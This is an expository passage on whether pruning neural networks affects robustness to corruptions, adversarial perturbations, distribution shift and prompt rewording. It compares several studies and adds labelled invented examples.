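Robustness tests change a model's inputs in ways that should not change the answer, such as slightly blurring a photograph or rewording a question. Some researchers found that pruned networks lose more accuracy than dense ones on such inputs, while others found pruned networks that lose less. The results depend on how the researchers pruned and retrained the network, its original size and how they measured the drop in accuracy.

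### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | What changes | What should stay the same | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption | Noise, blur, fog or compression in a test image | The object and its label | Accuracy, averaged over types and strengths of corruption |
| Adversarial perturbation | Tiny changes, calculated to make one particular model fail | The label and how the image looks to a person | Accuracy under attack |
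| Distribution shift | The source of the inputs, for instance photographs with unusual poses or settings | The task and the meaning of the labels | Accuracy on the new inputs |
| Rewording of a prompt | The phrasing, or the order of the answer options | The meaning and the right answer | Accuracy over all versions, and how often the answer stays the same |

Natural corruption and adversarial perturbation can look alike, but attacks are much harder to withstand. A common attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Meng, Teo and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Robustness-preserving Data-free Neural Network Pruning*, use as their standard test. It moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the model's loss:

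x_adv = x + ε · sign(∂loss/∂x)

Suppose the margin between a network's top two answers is a weighted sum of an image's 1,000 pixels, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.02 in the worst direction, the margin falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the margin typically moves by about 0.006. A network can therefore cope with random noise and still fail under an attack that changes each pixel by the same amount.

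Researchers need to compute the attack separately for the dense and pruned models because it uses each model's own gradients. Images designed to fool the dense model may be less effective against the pruned one, which would make the pruned model seem more robust than it is.

### Robust accuracy and consistency

Robust accuracy is the share of changed inputs that a model gets right. Consistency is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer before and after the change, whether or not that answer is right. (Prediction stability, by contrast, compares two models on the same input.) These invented results for 100 images show how the two can diverge:

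| Before the change → after it | Dense model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 70 | 66 |
| Right → wrong | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong → right | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong → same wrong answer | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong → different wrong answer | 5 | 4 |
| Robust accuracy | 72% | 67% |
| Consistency | 78% | 86% |

The pruned model is less accurate but more consistent, because it often repeats its mistakes when the input changes. Consistency does not imply accuracy, since a model that answered "horse" to every image would be perfectly consistent.

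Meng and colleagues define robustness as consistency, but when they choose which units to prune, they aim to maximise the number of inputs that the model gets right both before and after an attack. In the example, that number would be 70 for the dense model and 66 for the pruned one. Consistency also requires two versions of the same input, so researchers can't measure it on a distribution shift that consists of new photographs.

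### Pruned networks on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A

Hooker and colleagues tested their pruned ImageNet networks on ImageNet-C, which contains the ordinary test images with computer-generated corruptions at several strengths. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of these corruptions:

| Test images | Dense | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | Loss at 90% (points) | Relative loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
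| Clean | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 4.1 | 5.3% |
| Changed contrast | 42.3 | 41.3 | 38.0 | 4.3 | 10.1% |
| Changed brightness | 69.5 | 67.5 | 64.1 | 5.4 | 7.7% |
| Zoom blur | 37.2 | 34.6 | 31.8 | 5.4 | 14.5% |
| Shot noise | 43.8 | 39.9 | 30.8 | 13.0 | 29.7% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2 | 37.9 | 25.3 | 16.9 | 40.1% |

(The paper's main text attributes the 40% loss to shot noise, but its detailed results give it to impulse noise.)

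Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning greatly amplifies sensitivity to corruption. Their relative losses support this for every corruption, but the same drop in percentage points is a larger relative loss when the dense network's accuracy is already low. At 90% sparsity, the networks lost about 13 to 17 points on the three kinds of noise and 4.0 to 6.0 points on the other nine corruptions, compared with 4.1 points on clean images. The results are therefore strong evidence that heavy pruning makes these networks more sensitive to noise, but much weaker evidence that it makes them more sensitive to blur, fog or compression.

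The same caution applies to ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. Accuracy fell from 0.89% for the dense networks to 0.62% at 50% sparsity and 0.36% at 90%. The fall to 0.36% is a relative loss of 60%, but it means only about 40 more errors, because the dense networks classified 67 photographs correctly. The share of photographs with the right label among the network's top five answers is more informative, and it fell from 7.6% to 4.5%, or by about 230 photographs.

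### How far a network can be pruned

Liebenwein and colleagues turned the question around and asked how many weights a network can lose before it does noticeably worse on a given kind of input. They call this its prune potential:

prune potential = the highest sparsity at which error(pruned) − error(dense) ≤ δ

They set the tolerance δ to 0.5 percentage points. In this invented example, a developer measures accuracy on clean and noisy images at several sparsities:

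| Sparsity | Clean images (%) | Loss (points) | Noisy images (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0 | – | 78.0 | – |
| 50% | 92.1 | −0.1 | 77.7 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 91.9 | 0.1 | 76.9 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 91.6 | 0.4 | 75.0 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 90.2 | 1.8 | 70.5 | 7.5 |

The prune potential is 85% on clean images but only 50% on noisy ones. A developer who tested only clean images would choose 85% sparsity and unknowingly lose three points on noisy images.

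Liebenwein and colleagues found gaps of this kind in several real networks. They pruned either single weights or whole filters, and tested the networks on corruptions of medium strength. The table gives prune potential in per cent, averaged over the corruptions in the "corrupted" columns:

| Network and data | Weights, clean | Weights, corrupted | Filters, clean | Filters, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
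| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| WideResNet16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |

A network may tolerate much less pruning on some corruptions than its average prune potential suggests. ResNet20's average was about 67%, but its potential was close to zero for several kinds of noise. A potential near zero means only that light pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a point. The trends were similar when the researchers tried other tolerances up to five points.

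They also measured how much more accuracy a pruned network loses on corrupted images than on clean ones. In the invented example, this extra loss is 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6 points at 85% sparsity. For ResNet20, the extra loss reached about two points with weight pruning and three with filter pruning.

Based on these results, they advise developers not to prune at all if the inputs might change unexpectedly. That advice seems too strict for the WideResNet, which could still lose 95.7% of its weights. The researchers suggest that this wide, shallow network may handle noise better because it has spare capacity.

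### Compressed networks that became more robust

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argue that the earlier losses came from unsuitable pruning methods or from networks without enough spare capacity. They compared six methods on five networks, at sparsities from 50% to 95%, with five runs of each combination. They measured robustness as accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption.

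| Method | How it works | Robustness compared with the dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Prune the trained network once, then train it a little more | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | Remove small weights throughout training | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Train, prune, return the remaining weights to their early values and train again, in several rounds | Moderately higher |
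| Learning-rate rewinding | The same, but keep the trained weights and restart only the training schedule | Moderately higher |
| Edge-popup | Leave the random starting weights untrained and search for a good subnetwork | Often much higher |
| Biprop | The same, but with weights reduced to two values | Often much higher |

The two rewinding methods also matched or slightly improved clean accuracy. Edge-popup and biprop sometimes improved robustness even when clean accuracy fell slightly, so lower accuracy on clean images doesn't always mean lower accuracy on corrupted ones.

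To check that the results weren't specific to these 15 corruptions, Diffenderfer and colleagues added wave patterns of many different frequencies to the images. At 80% sparsity, networks found by edge-popup or biprop had lower error rates than the dense network at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 percentage points. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised the error rate by as much as 10 points at some frequencies. The researchers say they don't know why only certain methods help.

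Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?*, tested lottery tickets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Tickets with a suitable sparsity, which ranged from 20% to 99.08%, could match or beat dense networks on distribution shifts, uncertainty, interpretability and the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Pruning affected uncertainty and certain distribution shifts more than the rest. A developer who chooses the sparsity by clean accuracy alone may therefore miss a robust ticket.

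### Why the findings differ

Differences in sparsity and pruning method explain much of the disagreement. Hooker and colleagues used gradual magnitude pruning, one of the two methods that also reduced robustness in Diffenderfer and colleagues' tests. Hooker and colleagues' largest losses occurred at 90% sparsity, where the loss under impulse noise was 16.9 points, compared with 4.3 at 70%.

However, the retraining method can't fully explain the different results. Liebenwein and colleagues kept the trained weights after each round of pruning and repeated the full training schedule. This is learning-rate rewinding, which made networks more robust in Diffenderfer and colleagues' experiments. The results probably differ partly because of the size of the original networks. ResNet20 is small, and the larger WideResNet lost little prune potential in Liebenwein and colleagues' own tests.

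The two groups also measured different things, so both results can be true of the same network. A network that gains two points on each of 12 corruptions and loses three on each of the other three gains one point on average, so it counts as more robust by Diffenderfer and colleagues' measure. But if it loses more than half a point on those three corruptions at every sparsity, its prune potential for them is zero.

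Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training data, can restore some of the lost robustness. Liebenwein and colleagues included nine kinds of corruption when training and retraining ResNet20, and kept others for testing. On the kinds of image used in training, the network's prune potential was again about 85%. On some of the new corruptions, it was still much lower or varied widely between runs. The new corruptions belonged to the same broad families as those used in training (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), so the experiment doesn't show how well the network would perform under a completely different kind of change.

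Diffenderfer and colleagues also combined augmentation with pruning. A WideResNet-18 at 96% sparsity, trained on mixtures of altered images, reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, over two points more than a leading dense network with the same augmentation. The dense network had a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

The choice of dense network matters in other studies too. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* reports that untrained subnetworks of a large ResNet101 resisted attacks better than a dense ResNet18 of similar size that had been trained to withstand them. The difference was 3.6 or 1.2 points, depending on the attack's strength. This result is useful to a developer with room for only a small model, but it doesn't show that the subnetworks are more robust than a trained ResNet101.

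A poorly trained dense network is also easy to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues trained a dense ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. It reached about 90% accuracy with low learning rates, and lottery tickets matched it. With a higher learning rate, it exceeded 92%, and the tickets fell behind as soon as pruning began. Rewinding also gives the pruned network several full rounds of training, so a fair comparison would give the dense network the same number.

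Finally, the pruned and dense networks often differ in clean accuracy. Hooker and colleagues' networks at 90% sparsity had lost 4.1 points on clean images, and Kim's corruption results mostly moved in the same direction as clean accuracy. Comparing a pruned network with a dense one of equal clean accuracy would show whether pruning causes an additional weakness. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) raises the opposite possibility, that sparsity itself makes training more robust by limiting what the network can fit. It studies networks that are sparse during training, so its argument may not apply to networks pruned afterwards.

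### Pruning to resist attacks

Evidence on adversarial attacks is also mixed. Liebenwein and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which pruned networks were at least as robust as dense ones, and three in which they were less robust.

Meng and colleagues try to preserve robustness without using training data. When they remove a unit, they add its outgoing weights to those of a similar unit in the same layer, which then takes over its role. They prefer removals that change the output scores little and by similar amounts, because equal changes to every score leave the ranking of the answers the same, while a drop in the top score alone may let the runner-up overtake it. They report that their method preserves robustness well after removing 60% of the hidden units, and that it gives much better results than methods that remove all the selected units at once.

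### A guarantee for control policies

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Their networks control simulated robots, and an attacker slightly falsifies the robot's readings of its own state. The researchers prove a limit on how much reward the attacker can take away:

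reward without attack − reward under attack ≤ α · c · L · ε

Here ε is the size of the attack, c depends on how randomly the network chooses its actions, and α depends on the size of the rewards and how much future rewards count. L is an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. The researchers calculate it by multiplying together a measure of the size of each layer's weights. Setting a weight to zero can't increase that measure, so pruning can't raise L.

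A lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller actual loss. Suppose two neurons each copy an input x, and the output layer gives them weights of 3 and −2. The output is 3x − 2x = x, so raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. Magnitude pruning removes the weight of −2, and the same change now raises the output by 0.3:

| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| L, the calculated limit | √2 × √13 = 5.1 | √2 × 3 = 4.2 |
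| Actual sensitivity | 1 | 3 |

The guarantee has improved, but the network is now three times as sensitive because pruning removed a weight that cancelled out part of the input.

Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can be loose. If each later step counts 1% less than the one before, as is common, α is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward for one step. But no attack could reduce the total reward by more than 200 times that one-step reward. The limit therefore exceeds the largest possible loss unless c · L · ε is below about 0.01.

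The limit also applies to the difference between the rewards with and without an attack, not to the size of either reward. Suppose a robot earns 3,000 points without an attack and 1,800 under attack, and after pruning it earns 1,000 and 900. The loss has shrunk from 1,200 points to 100, but the pruned robot does worse in both situations. If a network's output did not depend on its readings at all, altering those readings would not reduce its reward.

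In their experiments, Pedley and colleagues pruned the networks gradually during training, when the guarantee doesn't fully apply because further training can make the remaining weights larger. They compared the results with an unpruned network trained to resist attacks:

| Simulated robot | Sparsity with the best balance | Effect of heavier pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30–50% | Normal performance declines beyond about 40% |
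| HalfCheetah | 50–70% | Normal performance holds until about 70% |
| Walker2d | 30–50% | Robustness collapses beyond 50% |

At the best sparsities, reward under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the unpruned network. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each sparsity using the same kind of scores they report. The collapse of Walker2d also shows that pruning can hurt measured robustness, despite the paper's title. The benefit was weaker and less consistent against an attack that alters the readings to make the robot's own estimate of future reward as low as possible.

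### Rewording questions and reordering options

A comparable test for a language model is to change a prompt without changing its meaning. The easiest way is to reorder the options of a multiple-choice question, because the right answer stays on the list and the question should be just as difficult. Wen and colleagues instead removed the options, which also takes away the help they give the model.

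Suppose a benchmark lists the right answer as option B. A developer moves it to each of the four positions in turn (the results are invented):

| Position of the right answer | Dense model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| A | right | right |
| B (original order) | right | right |
| C | right | wrong |
| D | right | wrong |

The models have the same score in the original order, but the pruned model's answers depend partly on position. Its average score over the four orders is 50%, compared with 100% for the dense model. Developers should compare the text of the chosen options rather than their letters, because a model that always answers "B" would otherwise look perfectly consistent. They can also count the questions that a model gets right in every order. A model that always chose the first option would average 25% but get no question right in all four orders.

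Paraphrases need more care because a small change in wording can change the correct answer. "Which of these is usually true?" and "Which of these is always true?" may have different correct options, so someone should check each pair before the test. Both models should then answer the same versions, and each should answer the original wording twice to measure how often its answers change without rewording. If rewording changes 6% of the dense model's answers and 11% of the pruned model's, while repeating the original wording changes 0.3% of each model's answers, pruning has probably made the answers more dependent on wording.

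Such a result wouldn't by itself show that the pruned model uses a shortcut, because a model with generally smaller margins will also change its answers more often. The evidence is stronger if the answers mostly change in one direction, such as towards the first option or towards options that repeat words from the question, and the developer then has a specific cue to test.

### Robustness as evidence about reasons

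When a model fails after an irrelevant change, its earlier correct answer probably had a weak basis. For example, people could classify Liebenwein and colleagues' noisy images as easily as the originals, so the noise had left enough evidence for the right answer, but the pruned networks were worse at using it. A weak basis isn't necessarily a wrong reason, though. A network might recognise a horse by the fine detail of its coat, which does belong to the horse, and fail because noise hides that detail.

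Passing a robustness test is evidence only about the changes the test includes. The Fisher-vector classifier could pass a fog test on tagged horse photographs as long as the copyright tag remained legible. It might even look more robust than a network that relies on the horse's outline, because sharp lettering can survive fog that blurs a distant animal. Adding more kinds of weather to the test would not reveal the classifier's reliance on the tag, but erasing the tag would, just as HANS reveals reliance on word overlap by making that cue misleading.
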